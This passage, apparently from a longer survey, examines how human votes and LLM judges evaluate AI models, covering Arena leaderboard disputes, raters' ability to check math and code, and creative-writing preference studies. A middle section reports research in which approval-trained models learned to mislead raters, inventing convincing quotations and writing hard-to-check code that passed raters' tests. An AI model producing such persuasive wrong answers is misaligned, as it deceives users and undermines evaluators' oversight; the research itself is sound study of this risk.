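Developers can also benefit from sampling error, without manipulating any votes, by entering several versions of a model and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies, and each copy's score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 15 points above the true value, so publishing only that score would overstate the model's quality.

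*The Leaderboard Illusion* argued in April 2025 that Arena allowed something close to this. Its researchers identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site from January to March 2025, and none from academic labs. Developers could see their variants' scores and choose which model to release, while the other scores stayed private. The researchers concluded that only some companies had known about this option.

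To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. A simulation suggested larger gains, but the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since more variants should raise the best score.

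Arena rejected most of this. It replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that larger companies make more models. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the best score benefits from that noise.

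Arena has a stronger argument about the size of the advantage. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, it objected that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between variants. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula for sampling error gives a similar result. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of five or six points, depending on the share of ties, and the highest score among 50 identical copies would be 12 to 14 points too high on average. That is enough to reorder closely ranked models, but far less than 100 points.

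Much larger gains are possible if the variants really differ, and most of the gain is then not luck. Arena argued that a large boost must come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best one. But "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters. For instance, Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick ranked far above the version released for download. New votes from the same kind of voter correct a lucky score, but they would still favour a model that appeals to those voters.

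Arena also said that it published only the score of the model a company released. This reply disappointed Willison because it didn't address companies that test dozens of models and publish only the winner. Arena's rule stops a developer from claiming one variant's score for another model, but the developer can still release whichever variant scored highest.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also raised the concern that companies with many models on the site receive more of its prompts and could train on them. It estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the experiment can't show how much the training would have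 helped with human voters.

Arena, then called LMArena, changed its rules to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. It removed the label after 2,000 post-release votes. The policy updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026) similarly labels any score that includes pre-release votes "preliminary" until "enough fresh votes" arrive. It also allows a model onto the leaderboard with as few as 1,000 votes, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, though Arena says it typically collects more. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

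Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered models in Arena. The paper discloses that Cohere began the investigation after noticing that one of its models appeared in few battles. Arena now sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported that the service gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of model performance, drawn from Arena's community of users. Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million within eight months of the service's launch. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, told users in *$100M in eight months* that their votes help to sustain "a free and independent platform".

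Arena sells to the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them satisfied, but that is not evidence that it has raised a customer's score. Outsiders can recalculate rankings from the votes that Arena releases, as Huang and colleagues did. They can't do the same for variants that a developer tested and withdrew, because Arena shares those results only with the developer.

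## Can raters tell which answer is correct?

When people vote to rank models on mathematics or code, correct answers improve a model's rank only as far as raters can recognise them. Whether a program sorts a list is a matter of fact, but a rater who doesn't already know the fact has to find it out, and harder problems take more time and skill to check. Most adults can check a restaurant tip, but few can check a proof in number theory in the minutes a vote usually takes. To everyone else, a proof with a fatal gap may look as good as a sound one.

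### Ways of checking

The most reliable way to check an answer is to solve the problem independently, but someone who could easily do that would have less need to ask an AI. Some answers can be checked with less work. For example, substituting a proposed solution into an equation is much easier than solving the equation.

Raters can test code by running it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site that runs both models' programs and lets users try and edit them before voting. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery website. Both versions looked reasonable as text, but when run, only one displayed a working grid of pictures. However, running a program tests only the inputs the rater tries. A program that handles a list of ten numbers correctly may still crash on an empty list.

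Reading the code line by line instead is onerous for long programs, according to *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), which found that some scientists relied on the model's own explanation of its code. That check is circular, because a model that misunderstood the task may explain its incorrect code with equal confidence. In *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), two developers also asked the model to explain its code, while four used external testing tools.

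Raters can also treat disagreement between two answers as a sign of error, which they can't do with a single answer. If the two totals differ, at least one is wrong, and the rater can look for the step where the answers first differ. The disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, and raters won't see any when both models make the same mistake.

Raters who can't check an answer can still judge it by its tone. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed factual errors in answers that sounded confident. Access to evidence doesn't always prevent such mistakes. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examined political statements that crowdworkers often misjudged even though they could search the web. For 13 of the statements, workers often relied on how plausible the claim sounded. In most of these cases, they had found a fact-checking site with the correct verdict, then changed their answer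 to fit their own opinion.

### Mathematics votes on Arena

Jung and colleagues measured how often Arena users vote for the correct answer. Many prompts that Arena tags as mathematics have no single correct answer, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 pick out those that do, which left 2,773. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then graded both answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two models agreed.

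| Answers in the pair | Share of pairs | Approximate number | Users' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, one wrong | 23% | 490 | Chose the correct answer 74% of the time |
| Both correct | 67% | 1,440 | Named a winner 56% of the time |
| Both wrong | About 10% | 210 | Not reported |

When only one answer was correct, users usually picked it, but far from always. They made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots. A reader can follow the method in such an answer and agree with it without noticing that the final figure is wrong.

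If users either recognised the correct answer or guessed, and their guesses split evenly, then 74% implies that they recognised it in 48% of pairs and guessed in the other 52% (48% plus half of 52% is 74%). This estimate is rough. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining 26% of votes were ties, so users may have chosen the wrong answer less often than the calculation assumes.

When both answers were correct, users declared a tie 44% of the time (counting "both are bad"), compared with 27.5% in the whole dataset, so correctness does affect their votes. But because most pairs contained two correct answers, users far more often chose a winner for some other reason. They did so in about 800 pairs where both answers were correct, and picked the only correct answer in about 365.

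Jung and colleagues suggest that explanation style decided those 800 votes. They had GPT-5.2 tag each answer for six traits, such as conciseness, step-by-step derivation and careful handling of assumptions. They then measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of traits both have by the number that either one has. Overlap averaged 0.3 in pairs where users named a winner between two correct answers, and 0.5 in answers paired at random. The most common traits among winners were conciseness (50%), elaboration (48%) and rich structure (39%).

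The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. GPT-5.2 assigned the traits by comparing the two answers in each pair, which favors traits that set them apart. Answers paired at random came from separate comparisons, so their traits could overlap more for that reason alone. A better test would compare the pairs that users called a tie with the pairs where they chose a winner. Conciseness and elaboration are near opposites, yet each appeared in about half of the winning answers, which doesn't point to one winning style. Voters may want different amounts of explanation for different problems, or differ in taste.

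Votes don't always match accuracy. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th on Arena overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. It was fourth for accuracy, which is still high, but voters put it above three models that gave correct answers more often.

### How far to trust the graders

All these figures depend on how accurately two language models graded the answers. The models had no answer key, and they saw both answers in one prompt, so a persuasive wrong answer could have influenced how they graded the other one. Requiring the two models to agree removes many errors that only one of them makes, but not the errors they share.

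Grading also gets less reliable as problems get harder. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) tested a language model that checks answers without solving the problem again. The model passed 86.7% of correct answers on grade-school problems, 60.8% on competition problems and 25.0% on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It passed at most 5.2% of wrong answers. When repeated attempts at a question all gave the same answer, the method accepted that answer unchecked, and on JEEBench 46.2% of those answers were wrong. Two models from different companies should share fewer errors than repeated attempts do, but their agreement still wouldn't prove that an answer is correct.

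A grader may also favour its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models judging answers to questions about medical images preferred their own to those of other models, and that on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. The Arena votes predate both graders, so neither was judging its own answers there. A grader could still favour answers from older models by the same company, but requiring both graders to agree should limit this.

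If the graders labelled some pairs the wrong way round, the 74% figure is too low, because users who voted correctly on those pairs count as mistaken. With 5% of pairs mislabelled, the true rate would be about 77%. The researchers also dropped the 630 pairs on which the graders disagreed. Those were probably harder than average for people too, so dropping them would make the figure too high for mathematics prompts as a whole. Nobody has checked a sample against worked solutions, so the size of either effect is unknown.

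### When training rewards approval

If raters miss some kinds of errors, training a model to win their approval could teach it to make those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models of about seven billion parameters each, which are now old and small.

In the first task, a model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from Arena votes. In the second task, a model wrote programs for difficult coding problems that had an average of 34 official tests each. To imitate raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official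 tests.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 raters for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten raters for the programming task, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

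| Task | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The raters tried at least as hard as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the models' training, and on programs they spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

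The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics than the untrained one, and kept its argument consistent. The untrained model sometimes defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, which raters noticed. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so raters relied on their tests. Some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test.

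An error rate of 58.5% on a two-way question is worse than guessing, and adding raters would not have helped. If each rater is right 41.5% of the time, independently and on every question, the majority of three is right only 37% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found in practice that larger crowds made more errors where the average person was usually wrong.

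### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each story off so early that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from the part the language model saw. The reward model saw none of the story. So neither model could learn much about which answers were correct, but the reward model could still reward arguments that sounded good. The training code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

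They then reran the version with the Arena-based reward model, using full stories and a newer model, which they prompted to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The cuts therefore explain why the model failed to learn the task, but they may not explain everything else in the original result.

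Wen's team replied within *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. The team argued that developers with little computing power often cut texts short, and that it had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. The second argument reasonably describes some raters, but the original paper presents the setup as ordinary training and doesn't mention that texts were cut short or that the story was withheld.

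The critics did not repeat the human study or the other two experiments. The raters' errors are therefore still good evidence that people with a few minutes and the source can accept persuasive wrong answers more often than plain ones. It is much less certain that ordinary training on human votes produces such answers, or that the effect would be as large. Chandna and colleagues themselves think the risk is real.

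A newer study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), points the same way, though its raters were language models. It followed a small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training on grade-school mathematics problems. The raters first saw only the model's final answers and accepted some wrong ones. When they were also shown the model's explanations for those wrong answers, they caught the error 71.7% of the time before preference training and 60.2% afterwards. The training may also have changed which problems the model got wrong, and the remaining errors could have been harder to spot.

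### Time, expertise and tools

People can judge competition mathematics fairly well when they have time and an incentive to be accurate. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students to judge answers to 40 problems at the level of an American high school competition. Half the answers were wrong. The students had passed a screening test and earned more for accuracy. They had about three minutes per problem and could not use paper, a calculator or a search engine. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the final answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the 2.7-point difference could easily be chance, but the explanations did not visibly help, perhaps because the students were already working out the problems themselves.

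How a model writes matters more when raters have less time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school problem was valid. The solutions came from a model trained only to reach correct answers. As training continued, they grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. A model can therefore become hard to check without learning from human approval.

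The effect of expertise is harder to isolate, because specialists usually also get more time, better instructions or more pay. The experts in Wu and Aji's experiment penalised factual errors that crowdworkers let through, but many of those crowdworkers had probably barely read the answers. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different skill. Wang and colleagues used specialists for science and code, but their agreement figures don't measure how often those specialists were right.

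BigCodeArena's ranking for code uses only conversations in which a program ran. The site recruited 15 volunteers with programming expertise and advertised in open-source communities, so its voters weren't a cross-section of the public. Measuring how much running the programs helped them would take a matched group who only read the code. There is indirect evidence that it helps, since most of the language models that Zhuo and colleagues tested as judges agreed with the voters more often when the models were also given the programs' output.

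Studies of LLM reviewers give more direct evidence on whether test results help. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six LLM reviewers judged a coding agent's changes to software. When they saw official test results instead of unchecked evidence, five rejected fewer acceptable changes, and two judged every change correctly. In another study, merely telling two LLM judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference. The quality of the tests also matters, since tests that a model writes for itself can reject correct programs. People might respond differently to the same evidence, but their own tests can mislead them too if they are too simple.

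### How difficulty changes the meaning of a vote

A simple formula connects two models' accuracy to the win rate between them. Let c be the chance that a rater picks the correct answer when only one is correct, and suppose that votes split evenly when both answers are right or both are wrong. Then:

win rate = 50% + (difference in accuracy) × (c − 50%)

On the AIME, the competition OpenAI cited in its announcement of o1-preview, the two models' accuracy differed by 35.3 percentage points (44.6% against 9.3%). The table shows the win rate o1-preview would get on such problems from correctness alone.

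| Chance that raters pick the only correct answer | Win rate for o1-preview |
|---|---|
| 100% | 68% |
| 84% | 62% |
| 74%, as on Arena | 58% |
| 50%, guessing | 50% |
| 41.5%, worse than guessing | 47% |

Even perfect raters would prefer o1-preview only 68% of the time, because both models would be wrong in about half the pairs. Raters as accurate as Arena's users would prefer it 58% of the time, even though it solves nearly five times as many problems as the other model.

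Difficulty affects both parts of the formula. On easy problems, nearly every answer is correct, so the difference in accuracy is close to zero and people mostly vote for the explanation they like. Harder problems separate the models, but they also push c towards 50%, and people increasingly vote for the answer that looks right. Votes are most informative about correctness on problems of intermediate difficulty, where one model is often wrong and a rater can still check the answers in the time allowed. That range is wider for a programmer who can run the code than for a visitor who only reads it. It also shifts as models improve, because the problems that still separate them become harder for people to check.

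OpenAI didn't say how long its trainers had, what tools they could use or whether they had answer keys. However accurately they judged the answers, correctness alone could not have produced a win rate well above 68% on problems like the AIME's. Some of the wins would have to come from how the answers were written, or from trainers giving credit for partial progress on problems that neither model solved.

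## What do raters judge in writing and other language tasks?

Language tasks involve some facts, such as whether a story follows its prompt, an edit keeps the author's meaning, or an email gives the right date. When both answers get these right, raters mostly judge how the words affect a reader. A rater who then prefers the sadder of two short stories hasn't made a mistake, whereas picking the wrong solution to an equation is a mistake even if nobody can show it in the time a vote takes.

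Sometimes that reader is someone other than the rater. Raters can report their own reaction to a story, but to judge an edit they have to guess what the author wanted to say and whether the author would accept the change. To judge a letter of condolence, they have to predict how a bereaved stranger would take it. Similarly, raters for Bamberger and colleagues judged which of two arguments about plastics was more persuasive, but nobody measured whether either argument changed a reader's mind.

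Low agreement can therefore be a finding in itself, because two raters who disagree about which story is more moving may both be describing their reactions accurately. But careless reading would also lower agreement, so researchers who want to report disagreement as a finding have to show that the raters were paying attention.

### Sixty pairs of short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared fiction by reasoning models and conventional ones. It paired the reasoning model GPT-5 with GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model. GPT-5 ran at two settings. In one, the length of its reasoning was set automatically, and in the other it reasoned about one and a half times as long.

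The researchers took 20 premises, 15 from a Reddit forum for story prompts and five from a website for writers. In one, a woman in a dress of leaves knocks during a storm, says she is the tree in the front yard and asks to come in. In each of three match-ups, two models each wrote a story of about 500 words for every premise, which made 60 pairs of stories.

Seven undergraduates in English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants and trained for the task, read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story. They picked the better story on each of five qualities and the one they preferred overall, and could not declare a tie. The table shows the share of votes for the reasoning model, with 95% intervals for the overall preference.

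| Question | GPT-5 (chooses its effort) against GPT-4o | GPT-5 (high effort) against GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 60.0% (43.4–77.5) | 62.9% (45.7–80.8) | 42.9% (27.4–57.5) |
| Authenticity | 55.7% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Empathy | 68.6% | 69.3% | 52.9% |
| Engagement | 58.6% | 65.0% | 39.3% |
| Provoking emotion | 70.7% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Narrative complexity | 55.0% | 52.9% | 58.6% |

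All three intervals for overall preference include 50%, so the study doesn't establish a winner in any match-up. Each figure comes from 140 votes. A 60.0% share would be a statistically significant lead if those votes were independent, but the published intervals also account for differences between readers and between pairs of stories, which makes them about twice as wide.

The results for separate qualities are a little clearer. Five of those 15 intervals exclude 50%, and all five favour the reasoning model: GPT-5 on empathy at both settings, emotion at one and engagement at the other, and DeepSeek-R1 on emotion. The researchers did not correct for testing so many results, but chance alone would usually produce only about one such interval. DeepSeek-R1's result depended on the question, as readers found its stories more emotional but tended to find them less engaging and to prefer the other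 story overall.

Readers agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level, averaged 0.070 across the six questions. On overall preference, two readers picked the same story 51.9% of the time. Agreement was highest on empathy, at 59.2%.

The stories were probably close in quality, which would lower agreement by itself. Ratings of the same five qualities were more reliable in an earlier study, whose stories ranged from human writing to the output of weak models from 2023. The average rating of a group of readers had a reliability of 0.60 in that study, compared with about 0.27 for the average of five readers in the new one.

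### Were the readers careless?

The researchers ran several checks and concluded that the disagreement reflects real differences between readers. Some of these checks are more convincing than others.

The researchers first looked at how long readers took. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest reader to 418 for the slowest, and everyone kept a steady pace. The researchers kept the fastest reader's votes because this person was an English major and a professional reader. But two stories contain about 1,070 words, so reading both in 108 seconds requires a speed of nearly 600 words a minute, which is too fast for most people to read with care and leaves no time for the six judgements.

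Next, they removed one reader at a time and recalculated the results. The overall share of votes never moved by more than 4.1 points, and removing the fastest reader moved it by at most 1.9. This shows that no single reader produced the result, but it is a poor test of whether readers paid attention. Someone who clicked at random would vote for the reasoning model about half the time, so removing that person would shift an average of 55.2% by less than a point.

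In a survey afterwards, all seven readers said they were confident in their judgements. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said tiredness would have changed some answers and two said it might have.

The votes themselves are better evidence. For six of the seven readers, one of the five qualities matched their overall preference well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, and the best-matching quality varied among readers. Random answers would not produce this pattern, but a reader who picked a favourite at a glance and then ticked it on most questions would also look consistent.

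Individual readers also differed in which model they preferred. One chose the reasoning model in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. If each of the seven readers had a 55% chance of choosing it in any pair, nearly all of them would have chosen it in about 43% to 68% of pairs. So at least some readers consistently preferred one kind of story, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

The researchers also cite three pairs on which all seven readers chose the same story, as a sign that readers could agree when the difference was clear. But seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60, so if there were only three such pairs, they are weak evidence that the readers could agree.

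The checks make it unlikely that most votes were random, and readers' written comments suggest that some cared most about clarity and others about emotional immediacy. But the study did not retest readers, so some of the disagreement may have come from readers who would have chosen differently a week later.

### An LLM judge that nearly always chose the reasoning model

The same researchers built an LLM judge from several Llama and Qwen models. They selected it because its scores correlated with readers' average ratings of 97 older stories (0.644). The judge scored each new story separately from 1 to 5 on the five qualities, and the story with the higher average counted as its choice. It chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while readers gave that model 55.2% of their votes.

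The gap looks larger than it is because one figure is a share of pairs and the other is a share of votes. If 55% of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would choose that model 100% of the time. This can't explain the DeepSeek result, though, because readers leaned towards DeepSeek-V3, while the judge chose DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs and matched readers' overall preference in only 30.0% of them.

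Sentence length may explain part of the judge's preference. Stories with shorter sentences got higher scores, especially for engagement (a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score), and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. The two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length, so something else must have produced the preference there. The reasoning model's story was less predictable to one of the judge's own models in all 60 pairs, which is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that the judge liked familiar-sounding text.

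Human readers also gave GPT-5 more votes in the pairs where its sentences were shorter. An analyst comparing mathematics answers might treat sentence length as presentation and adjust for it. But in fiction, the length and rhythm of sentences are part of what readers judge, so adjusting for length could remove some of the quality the study set out to measure.

LLM judges sometimes do better than this on subjective questions. In the study of arguments about plastics, GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority of human voters on 72.0% of pairs, although two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. That study collected nearly 60 votes per pair, so its majorities were much more stable than those of seven readers. A judge can predict what most people prefer even when individuals disagree, but this result may not hold for other texts.

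### What can a program check, and what can a rubric state?

The five qualities in the short-story study are an attempt to put a preference into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much such attempts leave out. They divide the preferences that people in a field share into three parts:

- **Verifiable:** what a program can check, such as whether a change to some software makes a failing test pass.
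- **Articulable:** what a rubric can state, such as whether the programmer's message explains what changed and why.
- **Tacit:** what people recognise but can't easily describe, so that a model can learn it only from examples.

The dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: code, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements are real decisions, such as upvotes, prizes and editors' choices, rather than comparisons by hired raters.

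For each task, the researchers trained one model to predict the decisions from the results of programs alone and another from programs plus an LLM's scores on a rubric. A full model could also read the texts and learn from examples of what people had chosen. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a preferred text above one that people did not prefer, so 0.5 is guessing. The share that neither programs nor the rubric captured is:

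unstated share = (full model's score − rubric model's score) ÷ (full model's score − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories, the full model scored 0.792 and the rubric model 0.665. The unstated share is (0.792 − 0.665) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5), or 43%. The table gives this and other examples.

| Task | Programs only | Programs and rubric | Full model | Unstated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: accepted changes on GitHub | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
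| Code: contest solutions that match the editors' approach | 0.743 | 0.734 | 0.737 | None |
| Mathematics: votes on answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Mathematics: answers that won a bounty | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.738 | 10% |
| Research papers: citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Stories: readers' upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Very short stories: an annual top 50 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | None |
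| Jokes: readers' upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |

Programs and rubrics together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. They captured more in humour than the researchers expected, because a rubric could describe much of what makes a joke popular, such as misdirection, even though a program could check little of it.

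Spangher and colleagues report unstated shares of 8% to 26% for mathematics tasks and 8% to 28% for code, though their detailed results show about 5% for a task based on contest mathematics and none for the coding contest. So even in these fields, people often prefer one answer for reasons that no test of correctness covers. On the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the person asking would accept. Criteria such as brevity and a lack of gaps in the argument did better. This may be because most of the posted answers were correct, as on Arena, or because the programs could check very little of a proof written in ordinary prose.

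The evidence for an unstated part is stronger for stories than for mathematics. A full model can learn irrelevant patterns, such as a tendency for the first answer posted to collect more votes. In a strict test, the researchers removed everything from its predictions that a list of suspect features could explain. What remained beat the rubric in only three of 13 tasks, which included story upvotes but neither of the Mathematics Stack Exchange tasks. The researchers consider this test too harsh, since a suspect feature such as length can also make a story better.

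The researchers also do not claim that the unstated share is tacit knowledge. Two people who read texts with large gaps often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name in a rubric, but an LLM may not judge them well. A better judge or better wording might shrink the gap, though the researchers tried both with little effect.

When used to judge fiction, a rubric may miss rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Across thousands of generated stories, the full model favoured these qualities, while the rubric model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue. For example, given 22 stories about a necromancer, the rubric model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the full model chose a first-person account with no dialogue. No human readers compared these choices, so they don't show which model picks better stories.

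Who makes the judgement also matters. Rubrics captured the most when experts picked a few winners and the least when a crowd voted. Unlike voters in a crowd, editors and prize juries may have to defend their choices, which would favour reasons they can state.

### Reward models on creative writing

A reward model learns from human votes, so it could in principle pick up preferences that nobody has written into a rubric. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight broad genres, from fiction and poetry to advertising. The researchers first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, so that a model could not succeed just by spotting mistakes.

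Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 1 meant formulaic. The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores were at least a point apart. It therefore leaves out the pairs that divided annotators most evenly, which should make it easier.

| Type of model | Number tested | Average accuracy | Range |
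|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3–81.8% |
| General language models as judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |

The ordinary reward models, which output only a score, were barely better than guessing on average. On an earlier test that included factual errors and unsafe answers, reward models were up to 95% accurate. Ying and colleagues conclude from this contrast that reward models mainly learn to detect objective faults.

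The paper reports 81.8% accuracy for reward models that reason first, but that is the best model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, so writing out the reasoning did not reliably help. Reasoning did not help the general models either. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while the best judge among them, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% without extended reasoning.

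Some of the detailed results may be unreliable. Two reward models have almost identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying error, although leaving one out would barely change the average. The paper also stresses that one model's accuracy swings from 18.2% on Chinese poetry to 61.5% on role-playing. But the poetry column includes scores of 18.2% and 81.8%, which match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, so the swings may come largely from tiny samples. Length may not be fully controlled either, because the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

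The near-chance average could also mean that the reward models had learned a different taste in writing from the annotators'. The annotators followed a rubric that rewarded originality and marked down predictable writing, but the people whose votes trained the models may have liked predictable writing that was clear and easy to read.

### When expert and general readers reverse the verdict

Which text wins can depend on who the raters are, even in translation, where accuracy matters more than in fiction. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) had professional translators evaluate translations that crowdworkers had already judged. The professionals ranked the systems very differently than the crowdworkers had and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. They also marked individual errors instead of giving each translation a general score, which may explain part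 of the difference.

Studies of fiction show a similar split. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists earlier comparisons of AI and human writing. Ordinary readers preferred the AI writing in two of them, including one that compared it with the work of famous poets such as Shakespeare. Literary experts preferred the human writing in two others. However, both studies with experts used professional writers, while one of the studies with ordinary readers used average writers, so the human texts may have been better in the studies with experts.

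Marco and colleagues then examined 101 readers' ratings of 1,471 stories from five datasets. They measured 17 textual features, such as sentence length and changes in mood, and estimated which best predicted each reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups: one, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes develop, varied expression and the emotional course of the story. But experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so differences between the stories could explain some of the contrast. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a smaller study of very short Spanish fiction, also found that judgements differed with readers' expertise and reading habits.

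The clearest comparison of trained writers and other readers as judges comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which showed both groups the same kinds of text under the same conditions. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. AI models did the same, either from a prompt with instructions and examples or, in ChatGPT's case, after further training on an author's complete works. The judges were 28 of these writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers recruited online. None of the judges knew which passages came from an AI.

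The table gives approximate win rates for the AI, converted from the paper's odds ratios. The paper also reports win rates directly for the specially trained model, and these show that the paper's odds ratios are the square of the ordinary odds of winning. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means a win rate of about 27%, not the 12% a reader might assume.

| Comparison with human writers | Trained writers as judges | General readers as judges |
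|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Specially trained AI, writing quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Specially trained AI, closeness to the author's style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

Trained writers preferred the quality of human passages to that of prompted AI writing by a wide margin, while general readers preferred the AI's. After the AI received the extra training, both groups preferred its writing, though general readers did so more strongly.

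Clichés and other recognisable habits of AI writing seem to explain some of the difference. The more confidently a detection program identified a prompted passage as AI-written, the less trained writers liked it, while general readers did not mark such passages down. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect. Further training of the AI removed most of the telltale signs, and the detector flagged only 3% of the resulting passages, compared with 97% of the prompted ones. The trained writers may have disliked the clichés themselves, or they may have guessed that a passage was AI-written and rejected it for that reason.

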